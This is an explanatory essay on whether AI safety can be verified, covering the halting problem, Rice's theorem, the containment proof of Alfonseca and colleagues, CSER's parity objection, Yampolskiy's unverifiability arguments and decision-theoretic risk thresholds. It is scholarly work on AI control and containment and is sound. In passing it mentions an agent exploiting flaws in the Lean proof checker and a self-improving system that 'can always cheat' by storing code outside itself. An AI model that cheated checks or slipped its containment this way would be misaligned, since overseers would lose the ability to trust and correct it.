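# The stakes reply: defending AI impossibility arguments while granting that no software can be verified

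## The theorems, the objection that they prove too much, and the reply

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions an algorithm can answer. Its best-known results show that for some precise yes-or-no questions, no single algorithm gives a correct answer in finite time for every input. Logicians call such questions undecidable. Since the mid-2010s, some computer scientists have applied these results to advanced AI and concluded that nobody will be able to verify or contain a superintelligence, a system that outperforms all humans in all domains. In this literature, verifying a particular program means proving, or checking exhaustively, that it meets a stated specification.

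Critics object that the theorems apply to programs in general, so if they show that nobody can vouch for a superintelligence, they also show that nobody can vouch for a pocket calculator. Since people vouch for pocket calculators with good reason, these critics conclude that the argument proves too much. This is called the parity objection. Some defenders of the impossibility arguments deny that the two cases are alike. Others accept that ordinary software is unverifiable too, but say that a superintelligence differs in how much harm its failure would do. This defence is called the stakes reply.

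### Halting, and Rice's generalization

A computer program run on a given input either eventually finishes or runs forever. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that always gives the right answer about which will happen, for every program and every input. No such algorithm exists. The result goes back to Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper dealt with an equivalent question, whether a machine will ever print a given symbol.

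The proof starts by supposing that some checker can always tell whether a program will halt. We can then write a new program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It loops forever if the checker returns "halts", and stops at once if the checker returns "runs forever". Either way, the checker is wrong about this program. The construction doesn't depend on how the checker works, so no checker can be right about every program.

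Although halting is undecidable, it is semi-decidable, which means that a finite number of steps can always confirm a "yes" but not always a "no". If a program stops, you can find that out by running it and waiting. If it is still running after a year, you know only that it has not stopped yet.

Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of its input-output behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and some lack it. For example, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every password checker, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which an algorithm can check by counting.

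### The program that halts and then does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied these results to AI safety in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Their 2021 paper of the same title, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, repeats the proof and adds a few important sentences.

They imagine two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running program R on input D will harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, blocks the run if the result is TRUE and allows it if the result is FALSE. A superintelligence is containable, on their definition, if a working Control exists. To show that Harm cannot exist, they build a third program out of an arbitrary Turing machine T (an idealized computer with unlimited memory) and an input I for it:

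```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans is a routine that does harm and finishes in finite time. The machine T runs in isolation, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T finishes. If T runs forever, the second line never executes, and the program is safe.

Now suppose that Harm exists. We could then find out whether any machine T halts on input I by giving Harm the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I). Harm would return TRUE if T halts and FALSE if it does not. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm does not exist.

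Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes the same construction using a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run a plan of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". The plan is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. His best example is a short program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century, says that no such number exists, so no gatekeeper can currently certify the program. Pérez-Acle ran it for various lengths, from ten steps to a million, and the safe stayed shut every time, but these runs can't show that it would never open.

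Running a program can confirm that it halts, but for safety in this sense, it can confirm only violations. One run in which the safe opens proves that a program is dangerous, but no number of uneventful runs proves that it is safe. A rule like "every customer must eventually get an answer" is harder to check than "never open the safe". Pérez-Acle proves that finite evidence cannot in general confirm even violations of such a rule, since an unanswered customer may be waiting for a slow program.

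Writers on both sides tend to cite Rice's theorem for all of this, which is slightly inaccurate. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, while a harmful act happens during a run. They therefore prove the result directly from the halting problem, assuming that at least one unsafe program exists, and that simulating another machine before running the unsafe program neither causes a violation nor prevents the one that follows once the simulation has halted. Alfonseca and colleagues' construction meets both assumptions, with HarmHumans as the unsafe program.

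### What the construction leaves open

Alfonseca and colleagues show that every checker gets some program wrong ($\forall C\,\exists P$). It does not follow that some single program defeats every checker, and for one program on one input that claim is false. If one checker always returns "harmful" and another always returns "harmless", one of them is right about the program. Neither is useful, because you have no way to know which one to believe, but they show that undecidability applies only to infinite families of cases, never to a single case. The 2021 version includes a sentence, missing from the preprint, explaining that the halting theorem means nobody can predict every program, though some programs can be predicted.

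Every checker still goes wrong on infinitely many programs. If it failed on only finitely many, you could list the exceptions and patch it to get a perfect checker, which is impossible. Kang and Kim prove a version of this for automated testers that stop after a while. Any such tester returns "no violation found" on infinitely many programs that do contain a violation, however good its guesses are.

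A proof that a particular program is safe does not have to go through its runs one by one. Kang and Kim describe the usual form of such a proof, an invariant, which is a property of the program's state that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out the violation. Suppose a program sets a counter to zero, adds two to it forever, and opens the safe if the counter ever reads seven. Watching the program run can never establish that the safe will stay shut. But zero is even, adding two to an even number gives an even number, and seven is odd, so the safe never opens. Existing verified software rests on larger proofs of this kind. However, whatever formal theory you choose, some safe programs have no proof of safety in it, and there is no rule for when to give up a search that keeps failing.

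The definition of containment is also very demanding, since control must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A guard that blocks everything prevents all harm and fails only because it blocks harmless runs too. A guard that admits only programs with a machine-checked safety proof does better, though it still rejects some harmless ones. The theorem does not rule out either guard. Computer scientists long ago relaxed the halting problem in the same way. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, require a tool's answers to be correct but let it return "unknown", and useful tools exist that meet this weaker requirement.

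Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting theorem does not apply to them. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, and in principle someone could examine every one. Kang and Kim argue that this offers no practical escape, because $n$ runs to billions. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI agents with bounded memory and running time. Deciding whether such agents are safe becomes possible but is PSPACE-complete, and nobody expects an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems. I would not put much weight on the finiteness point in either direction.

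These are all worst-case results. They show that every method fails on some instance, but not how common such instances are. Pérez-Acle says he is not estimating the probability of harm, and after simulations on 2.2 million random programs he describes the obstruction as adversarial rather than typical, meaning that the bad cases arise mostly when someone tries to construct them.

### The parity objection

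The 2021 paper got a lot of press. The Max Planck Society, which runs the institute where two of the paper's authors worked, published a text headlined *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Further down, the text gives the actual finding, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. The objection is largely about the difference between these two claims.

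The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published its rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, on 25 February 2021. The response accepts the mathematics, which it traces to Rice, but disputes the inference. It notes that if the popular reading were right, people would have to pull resources out of formal verification and AI safety research. Its counterexample is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. An argument like that of Alfonseca and colleagues would seem to make this program unpredictable, along with every other program, yet its behaviour is plainly predictable. Engineers predict the behaviour of far more complicated software every day, and formal verification has even guaranteed the correct implementation of an operating system.

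They argue that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. They observe that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and programmers can also choose to write code that is easy to analyse.

One of the response's co-authors put the objection more bluntly in an online discussion titled *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, writing that such reasoning "proves too much". Another participant added that in programming languages such as Idris and Coq, every program that passes the type checker is certain to halt, so a machine routinely proves termination.

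As stated, the counterexample is a little unfair to Alfonseca and colleagues, who connect the theorem to superintelligence through an added assumption. Their Assumption 2 says that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program given to it, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A program that prints one line does not satisfy this. CSER saw this gap and answered that an AI "could be in principle engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines". The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, yet nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle.

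Five years later, that suggestion no longer describes well what companies build. Franco and Gershenson start from the fact that current agents connect a fixed language model to a general-purpose computer, on which the model writes and runs code. They define a "relay" agent that runs a tool on the user's input and, if the tool ever returns, runs a dangerous program. The relay is unsafe on an input exactly when the tool halts on it. For a suitable tool, no algorithm can sort the safe inputs from the unsafe ones, even though there is only one agent, fixed in advance. So the contrast between arbitrary and particular programs does not remove the problem when the particular program accepts arbitrary programs as input.

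I do not think this rescues the original inference. It is easy to show that the relay is not safe on *all* inputs, because the tool halts on some of them. The undecidable problem is sorting the safe inputs from the unsafe ones, and an engineer can respond by putting the dangerous program out of reach. More importantly, web browsers and phones also run code that strangers wrote. Assumption 2 does draw a line, but much everyday software falls on the same side of it as the superintelligence. The parity objection therefore survives, with a better example than the one CSER chose.

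CSER's writers dispute the claim that predicting AI is impossible in principle, but they do not claim it will be easy. They say that complex programs can have unintended consequences and that this is a serious source of risk.

### Three answers, and the one that accepts the objection

A defender can deny that AI and ordinary software are on a par. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, does so by appeal to self-modification, which he models as an operation that turns one program into the next. He proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether the next version will be safe, given that the current one is certified safe. Lasting certification is then available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he identifies with narrow AI. But he allows that a proof about one fixed system at one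 moment is possible. The general result also does not rule out proofs about particular self-modifying programs, such as one that does nothing but rewrite a line of its own source and restore it, over and over.

Alternatively, the defender can weaken the conclusion. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues added a sentence, absent from the 2016 preprint, saying that in the best case people will have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. This concession is sensible, but it removes most of the argument's force, since bridges and aircraft also have a positive failure rate. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, weaken the conclusion differently. They accept that checking an arbitrary finished model for alignment is undecidable, and infer that developers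 should assemble models from operations already proven aligned, so that the architecture itself guarantees alignment.

The remaining option is to accept the parity and appeal to the stakes. Alfonseca and colleagues move towards it in their closing discussion, and it suits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy especially well, because his notion of "unverifiability", as Gumbau Mezquita notes, covered mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents alike from the beginning. Written out, the argument runs:

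1. Nobody can verify any software with certainty.
2. A failure of a superintelligence would be catastrophic.
3. A superintelligence would search for gaps in any check that people put on it.
4. There would be no second chance: after the failure, nobody would be able to repair the system or the damage.
5. Therefore the limits that people tolerate in other software are decisive for superintelligence.

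The defender accepts step 1, even though it is stronger than anything Turing or Rice proved. Their theorems leave the even-numbered counter provably safe. To doubt that proof, a defender has to rely on the words "with certainty" and ask whether the proof checker is itself correct. The question is fair, since Kang and Kim report that Lean, a widely used proof checker, needed fixes in 2026 for flaws in its core, one of which an OpenAI agent had turned into two ways of deriving a falsehood. But it is a different question from decidability, and it is not obvious that step 1 needs the theorems at all.

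Steps 2 to 4 contain no computability theory. They challenge the reasons why living with unverified software has worked so far. When a phone app crashes, little is lost, the failure is accidental, and a patch arrives the next week. The defender claims that if none of these three conditions held, the everyday record of getting by without proofs would no longer be reassuring. Engineers have some experience of losing the conditions one at a time. Faulty aircraft software can kill hundreds of people, and security software faces opponents who look for its weak points. Neither fact has persuaded people that safe flying or banking is impossible, so the argument depends heavily on whether all three conditions would really be absent at once for a superintelligence, and how firmly that claim holds.

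## What defenders concede about ordinary software

Roman Yampolskiy, who teaches at the University of Louisville and holds that nobody could control a superintelligence, has conceded more about ordinary software than any other defender. His fullest concession is in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). The paper is mostly about mathematics and extends unverifiability to all formal systems. He writes that mathematicians had long treated unverifiability as folklore and that he wanted to give people something to cite.

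### Who checks the checker

A verifier, in Yampolskiy's sense, is anything that can check that each step of a proof follows from the axioms. It may be one mathematician, the whole profession or a computer program, and all of these make mistakes. Yampolskiy repeats an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. More readers help, but nobody can say how many are enough. Programs can check much longer proofs than people can, but then someone has to check the program, and whatever checked the program, and so on without end. This is the verifier regress. The chain typically ends with a single person, whom nobody knows how to verify. He concludes that more checks can bring the probability of correctness closer to one but never guarantee it.

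Having a verifier check itself does not settle whether it is correct, because a faulty verifier may have exactly the fault that makes it report that it is correct. Gödel also proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Roman Yampolskiy compared self-verification to declaring yourself the greatest guy in the world.

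The regress also applies to software, because proving a program correct is a special case of proving a theorem. Software starts from a worse position, too. Yampolskiy cites figures of two to fifty bugs per thousand lines of code, and companies release most software without trying to verify it formally. He concludes that software can be verified only probabilistically.

This concession is smaller than it seems. Suppose that one proof in three is faulty, in line with the estimate above, and that each check passes every sound proof but misses a fault one time in ten. A proof that passes three independent checks then has about a one in two thousand chance of being faulty, and every further check divides that chance by ten. The chance never reaches zero, but it soon becomes smaller than most risks people take without thinking. But the checks may not be independent. Two proof checkers may run on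 the same faulty processor or start from the same mistaken specification, in which case the second reduces the chance of a fault by much less than a factor of ten.

Yampolskiy acknowledges that the limit is mild. He writes that probabilistic methods should be able to give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He ends his acknowledgements by remarking that his own argument is also subject to unverifiability, and so "is certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

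The step from software to AI is much weaker. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can verify an AI because an AI can serve as a verifier, and nobody can verify verifiers. But the same argument applies to any verifier, including a proof checker of a few hundred lines, so it cannot show that a superintelligence is harder to verify than that checker is.

He does give other reasons for treating AI as special. It learns new behaviours and acts partly on its own in situations that its designers never saw. He also compares capability and control to position and momentum in quantum mechanics, proposing that you get more of one only by giving up some of the other, but he offers this as an analogy and doesn't derive it. And he quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the formal verification of an operating-system kernel, as saying that if you want truly unexpected behaviour, "then by definition you cannot verify that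 it is safe". That doesn't follow, because you can prove a limit on what a system does without predicting everything it does within that limit. A strong chess program plays moves that surprise its programmers, and they can still prove that it never plays an illegal one.

### The quarrel over program proofs

Computer scientists had made most of these points about ordinary programs long before anyone applied them to superintelligence. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, use it and find other proofs. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody does this with them, and the three concluded that such proofs could not earn the same trust. Brian Cantwell Smith added in 1985 that a correctness proof relates a program to a model of the world, so a program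 proved correct may still not do what its makers intended. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that "program verification" is ambiguous, because "program" can mean either an algorithm or a running program. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can guarantee what a running program will do, since that is a physical process. Fetzer also raised the regress problem of how anyone verifies the verifiers.

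Yampolskiy quotes De Millo and his colleagues, Smith, and Fetzer. Machine-checked proofs have since answered part of the 1979 complaint by De Millo and his colleagues, because a program can check proofs that are too tedious for people to read, though people must then trust the program instead of the readers. Smith's and Fetzer's point is harder to answer, because even a flawless checker, which would end the regress of verifying each verifier, would leave a gap between the model and the machine. None of these arguments needs the halting problem, and none of these writers concluded that people should stop writing software. De Millo and his colleagues wanted programmers to care about reliability and worry less about verifiability.

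### Undecidable and fallible

In this literature, "unverifiable" refers to two problems. One is undecidability, the limit Turing and Rice proved. The other is fallibility, meaning that any particular answer, including a proof, comes from a checker that may have made a mistake.

Fallibility and undecidability can each occur without the other. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each empty or marked with a nought or a cross, so a program that plays the game faces at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions. A checker can go through them all, so undecidability doesn't prevent verification, although the checker could still contain a bug. Conversely, a computer that never made errors would produce proofs beyond doubt, but by Turing's argument it still couldn't decide the halting problem. More checking can therefore reduce the risk of error without making an undecidable problem decidable.

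The verifier regress is about fallibility, not undecidability. In the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem sixth among seven further obstacles, between hardware failures and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The others include assumptions that a proof leaves unstated, proofs that nobody understands, and proofs too long for anyone to read, such as one that takes up 200 terabytes. His case that software is unverifiable would be the same without Rice's theorem. He gives undecidability a little more space in the part on AI, where he quotes David Jilk as saying that there can be no general automated procedure for verifying that an agent absolutely conforms to a fixed set of rules.

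Six years later, Rice's theorem has a more prominent place in Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which collects limits and impossibility results from thirteen fields, including astronomy, as evidence that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Under computer science, he starts with Rice's theorem and calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible", although non-triviality in the theorem has no degrees.

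He then grants the critics' main point, writing that AI safety researchers are correct that they don't have to judge an arbitrary AI, because they can design a particular one with the properties they want. He also reads Alfonseca and colleagues as proving that containment is unsolvable "but only for arbitrary programs". The best-known defender of unverifiability therefore agrees with CSER on the mathematics.

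He answers by estimating how many researchers work on safety. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people and a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100, so the share is about 1%. If each safety researcher is ten times as productive as a colleague, the chance that one of them builds the first general AI is about 9%. He says that leaves a 91% chance of still having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

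Attendance is a rough guide to who will build what, but the word "arbitrary" is a larger problem. A program written by careless people is still one particular program, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof that it is safe. Their carelessness does make such a proof much harder to find, which is a serious practical worry.

Gumbau Mezquita uses Yampolskiy's term "unverifiability" but defines it differently. His formal version covers undecidability and checks that are possible in principle but would take far too long. It leaves out the chance that the checker errs, which was Yampolskiy's main point. Gumbau Mezquita also reworks the regress. He argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so the supervisor's safety is also undecidable, and adding a supervisor for the supervisor only raises the same question again.

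Yampolskiy's regress covers every program, while Gumbau Mezquita's starts only when the system being audited is a general intelligence. The checker for a payroll program need not be a general intelligence, so the second regress does not apply to ordinary software. It is therefore a reason to deny the parity objection.

The claim that an auditor must match what it audits is doubtful, however. It may hold for an auditor that has to work out from scratch whether a system is safe. An auditor that reads a finished proof has a far easier job, because it only has to confirm that each step follows, and a small program can do that for a proof it could never have found. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports dividing the work this way. It proves that no fixed verifier can certify every case of policy-compliant behaviour once the cases have high enough Kolmogorov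 complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. The paper places the limit on universal verification and recommends that each case come with its own certificate for a checker to read.

### Where the concession stops

Taken literally, the regress covers every program ever written, and Yampolskiy sometimes does take it literally. In the 2022 survey he repeats what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security. It holds that every security system will eventually fail, and that if yours has not failed you should "just wait longer", so no observation could count against it.

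But elsewhere in the same survey, Yampolskiy describes a static tic-tac-toe program as verifiable at the source-code level and "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He sets it aside because he wants to study the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves the easy cases for later work.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that people want proof-level confidence in the software that controls satellites and nuclear power plants, and that for small deterministic programs they can get it by checking that the code does what its design requires. He said they do not know how to do this for software that keeps learning and rewriting its own code, or how to prove things about the physical world or people's mental states. Fixed code can be checked at a given moment, but it is much harder to guarantee that code keeps its important properties as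 it changes. When Fridman asked whether a self-improving system could be verified at all, Yampolskiy said no, because such a system "can always cheat", for instance by storing part of its code outside itself.

These statements fit together only if "verify" has two meanings. In the strict sense, to verify a program is to become certain about it. Nobody has ever done that, even for tic-tac-toe, and defenders concede this point to the critics in full. In the ordinary sense, to verify a program is to check it so well that no sensible person still doubts it. Yampolskiy agrees that people regularly do this with small programs. He told Fridman that some people argue that two plus two may not be four, but that he is not that extreme. He therefore partly denies the parity between ordinary software and AI in this second sense, since he thinks small fixed programs can be verified and learning systems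 cannot.

Yampolskiy distinguishes small fixed programs from systems that change themselves, but much of the software people use every day lies somewhere between the two. A web browser has millions of lines of code, its makers replace parts of it every few weeks, and nobody has verified all of it in either sense. A trained language model resembles the tic-tac-toe program in one way, because its numerical weights stay the same until a developer changes them. Yampolskiy's criterion of fixed code therefore doesn't rule out verifying it, and the obstacles are its size and the lack of any exact statement of what it is supposed to do. It becomes more like a self-modifying program when developers let it write and run code, or keep notes that shape what it does next. The distinction is real, but it doesn't answer a critic who compares AI with a browser, so Yampolskiy needs the argument from stakes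 to answer that comparison.

By September 2026 he was drawing the contrast in terms of testing. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he gave the example of a tool that schedules flights. Its makers can foresee and test the awkward cases, such as a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive. With a system that does new physics, nobody knows what to test for, because nobody knows what it will come up with. This is a better argument than the regress, since it explains why one program might be harder to check than another. It doesn't rely on the theorems or the fallibility of proof checkers. The difference is still one of degree, because browser makers can't list every web page their program will have to handle either.

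In the same interview he said that some colleagues respond to his work by saying that "there is no safe software", that everyone knows this, and that they don't see why he is talking about it. They share the parity objector's premise, which he doesn't dispute. He told his host, Nate Hagens, that safe superintelligence would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however much it improves and whoever attacks it. He doesn't think any complex software has that property, and he said it was even less likely for something smarter than all of humanity combined. He did not explain at that point why people should reject imperfect safety in superintelligence when they accept it in other software. The stakes reply is only implied by the rest of the conversation.

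The description of *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of The Great Simplification, presents safe superintelligence as "a mathematical impossibility". Yampolskiy talks of publishing further proofs, but he also says that the conclusion is just common sense and that he's surprised it took him almost a decade to reach it. His view of ordinary software has hardly changed in ten years, but his proposed remedy has. In 2024 he favoured a pause until certain safety capabilities existed, and he now favours a permanent ban.

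Yampolskiy made a second concession in 2026, about people. On The Great Simplification, Hagens asked him whether controlling AI was a new problem or an extreme version of an old one, and he chose the extreme version. He said that societies have developed morals, ethics and lie detectors but have never produced a safe human, since any employee may steal data and any spouse may cheat. In his view, people have lived with this because they are roughly equal in power, so a group can control an individual. He expects that to stop working with a machine a million times smarter. His argument has the same form as the stakes reply, because he grants that the ordinary case also lacks a guarantee and then identifies the condition that made this tolerable.

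### When the stakes come in

In the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy concedes that no software can be fully verified but does not make the stakes reply. He mentions the potential impact of intelligent software and ends by calling superintelligence "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe", though by his own account that description applies equally to a spreadsheet. He tells readers to remember that fully accurate verification is impossible and to "act accordingly", without saying what that would involve.

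By 2022 Yampolskiy was arguing that the best anyone can hope for is safer AI, and that this is not enough when the existence of humanity is at risk, because with impacts on that scale "there is no such thing as partial safety". The clearest statement of this view is in Yampolskiy (2023), *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, a *Nautilus* essay he wrote with Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher. In a sentence close to one in the 2016 paper, they argue that just as people can have only "probabilistic confidence" in mathematicians' proofs and engineers' software, their ability to explain, predict and verify AI is at best limited. They then give the stakes reply, that when the stakes are so high, it is "not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence" about control.

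The two sentences fit together less well than they seem to. "Just as" joins things that differ enormously in degree. Nobody seriously doubts a theorem that thousands of people have used for a century, whereas engineers can predict rather little of what a large neural network will do. If the trouble with AI is that confidence in it is low, the comparison with theorems adds nothing, and better methods might raise the confidence. If the trouble is that the confidence is merely probabilistic, no progress could help, because on the essay's own account confidence in a theorem is probabilistic too. Hunt and Yampolskiy probably mean both. They compare continuing to build to Russian roulette with a live round in almost every chamber, which is a claim that the risk is very large. The regress is unnecessary for that claim and doesn't support it.

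Yampolskiy's own history with formal proof shows the same mixture. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that around 2011 he had proposed mathematical proofs as the way to make AI safe, but later realised that they would not get anyone to a hundred percent. They might reach 99.9, he said, and getting closer would take exponentially more resources. His objection here is about the resources needed. In the example of the proof checks above, each extra factor of ten took one more independent check, which requires few resources. He would be right about exponential growth if independent checks soon run out, and they may run out almost at once for a system that nobody can specify precisely. But then we need to know how good the available checks are, which we can't learn from the general statement that no check is perfect.

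Other writers concede as much about proofs without taking the further step. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, wrote in 2013 that people can never be completely certain that their formal reasoning is free of errors, so readers should not take phrases like "provable safety" as the offer of a 100% guarantee. His point was about labels, and his institute went on looking for proofs. Carlson, whom Yampolskiy quotes in the survey, does base the concession on computability theory, saying that the general problem of validating ordinary computer programs is "formally undecidable". According to another passage in the survey, on proving that an agent will behave, "manual proof remains a possibility", but its feasibility is doubtful, partly because someone would have to redo the proof for every new version of the code.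 Whether this rules out manual proof depends on how often the system changes and how much of the old proof still holds after each change.

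## The first premise: the size of the possible loss

Hunt and Yampolskiy hold that probabilistic confidence is not acceptable when the stakes are as high as they are with superintelligence. People act on probabilistic confidence all the time, so the claim must be that a large enough possible loss changes how much confidence they need. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple way to calculate the confidence needed.

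### How much risk a gain can justify

Suppose that people gain B if they build a system and it works, that they lose L if it fails, and that the chance of failure is p. Count not building as zero. On average, building is then worth $(1-p)B - pL$, which is more than zero only if

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. He thinks there is a one in five chance that the ice will break, and falling in would be exactly as bad as the skating is good. B equals L, so the threshold is a half and he should skate. Now suppose the water is so deep and cold that falling in would be a thousand times as bad as the skating is good. The threshold drops to 1/1001, or about 0.1%, so he should not skate, even though the ice and his knowledge of it are the same as before.

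The first premise applies the same reasoning to software. A wrong answer from a pocket calculator usually wastes a few minutes, so people can sensibly rely on calculators that nobody has proved correct. If a superintelligence's failure would do a thousand times as much harm as its success would do good, a 1% chance of failure is about ten times too high. A defender can therefore consistently treat the two cases differently while agreeing that nobody has certainty in either.

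It is harder to say whether a thousand is a reasonable ratio. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the economic growth that advanced AI might bring. If the only risk came at the moment AI takes over, the planner would accept 0.28%, which corresponds to a loss about 356 times the gain. If the disaster came fifty years later, because people turned out to be unable to correct the AI, the planner would accept a 1.2% chance of it, plus a tiny immediate risk. If the risk kept rising with consumption, the planner would never go ahead.

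Lex Fridman said on his podcast that the engineers he talks to put the chance that AI kills everyone at roughly 1 to 20%. Even the bottom of that range is more than three times the planner's limit. If these estimates are roughly right, the first premise alone is a strong argument against building. If the true risk is one in a million, the same formula favours building. The theorems of Turing and Rice don't change the result in either case, because they don't establish how likely a failure is.

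L is also harder to estimate than these figures suggest. Hunt and Yampolskiy follow the philosopher Toby Ord in counting the whole of humanity's likely future, which could last billions of years. That makes L enormous, but B is enormous too if the benefits last as long. Suppose a good superintelligence would make every future year twice as good and a bad one would end humanity. The gain and the loss would then be equal however long the future was, and the threshold would be 50%.

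A long future produces a tiny threshold only if the gain from building is short-lived. It would be if people could build the same system safely a century later, because building now would then gain them only a hundred better years. With a million years at risk, the threshold is then 0.005%. So the long future is a strong argument against building soon, but a much weaker one against ever building. Yampolskiy now wants a permanent ban, which requires an argument against ever building.

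Not building has risks of its own, too. Suppose there is a chance r that the same loss happens anyway, through a war or a pandemic, and that a working superintelligence would prevent it. Building then pays if

$$p < \frac{B + rL}{B+L}.$$

If L is a thousand times B and r is 1%, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. So people who expect a superintelligence to protect them from other disasters will accept much more risk than people who don't, even if they agree about everything else.

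*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows how far apart careful estimates can be. It weighs the health benefits of a year of science against the chance that science leads to a technology that kills everyone, and calculates how valuable the future would have to be for the two to cancel out. If the yearly risk is 0.023%, as experts in the relevant fields estimated, the future would have to be worth between 95 and 472 years of the present population's wellbeing, depending on how the model treats health. With estimates from superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, the range is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. The two groups' break-even points are about 200 times apart, mostly because their risk forecasts differ.

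Yampolskiy doesn't think anyone can do this calculation. When Fridman brought up cars, whose benefits most people think are worth the deaths, Yampolskiy answered that such a judgment requires data. With AI, he said, people would gain $10 trillion and lose an unknown number of lives. That would be an experiment on eight billion people who have not consented and couldn't give informed consent to something they don't understand. The consent objection is serious, but it doesn't depend on the size of the loss, since it would also count against a risky experiment on eight people.

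In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) answers the point about data by observing that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice. He discusses the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about one in 100 launches. Although these figures differ a thousandfold, both can be above the threshold if a failure would be bad enough.

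### When the loss is infinite

For any finite L, some small risk is worth taking. If L is a million times B, the threshold is about one in a million. Yampolskiy's claim that there is "no such thing as partial safety" implies a threshold of zero, as does the essay with Hunt if read literally. A threshold of exactly zero requires an infinite L, and it makes even the smallest doubt about a proof a reason not to build.

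But an infinite loss rules out every other option as well. If there is even a tiny chance that humanity will die out because it lacks a superintelligence, for example by failing to deflect an asteroid, then not building one also has an infinite expected loss, and the formula cannot rank the two options.

One way to repair this is to choose whichever option makes the infinite loss less likely. But under that rule, people should build a superintelligence that has a 5% chance of killing everyone if their chance of dying out without it is 6%. The defender would then have to argue about which probability is larger, and demanding certainty was supposed to avoid that argument.

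Another repair is to use the minimax rule, which Jeffrey takes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Under this rule, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, so it might appeal to someone who, like Yampolskiy, thinks nobody can put a number on the risk. Jeffrey calls it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". It doesn't settle this case either, because extinction is a possible outcome of both building and not building, so the worst outcomes are equally bad.

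Price considers a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the alleged disaster is big enough, anyone can forbid anything by alleging a big enough disaster. He grants that the objection is reasonable, but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. This is a good answer, and it also means that defenders don't need an infinite loss, since a very large but finite loss is enough at a probability of several per cent.

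### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science were discussing the link between stakes and evidence in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, we need stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of something toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had consciously put the problem in that form.

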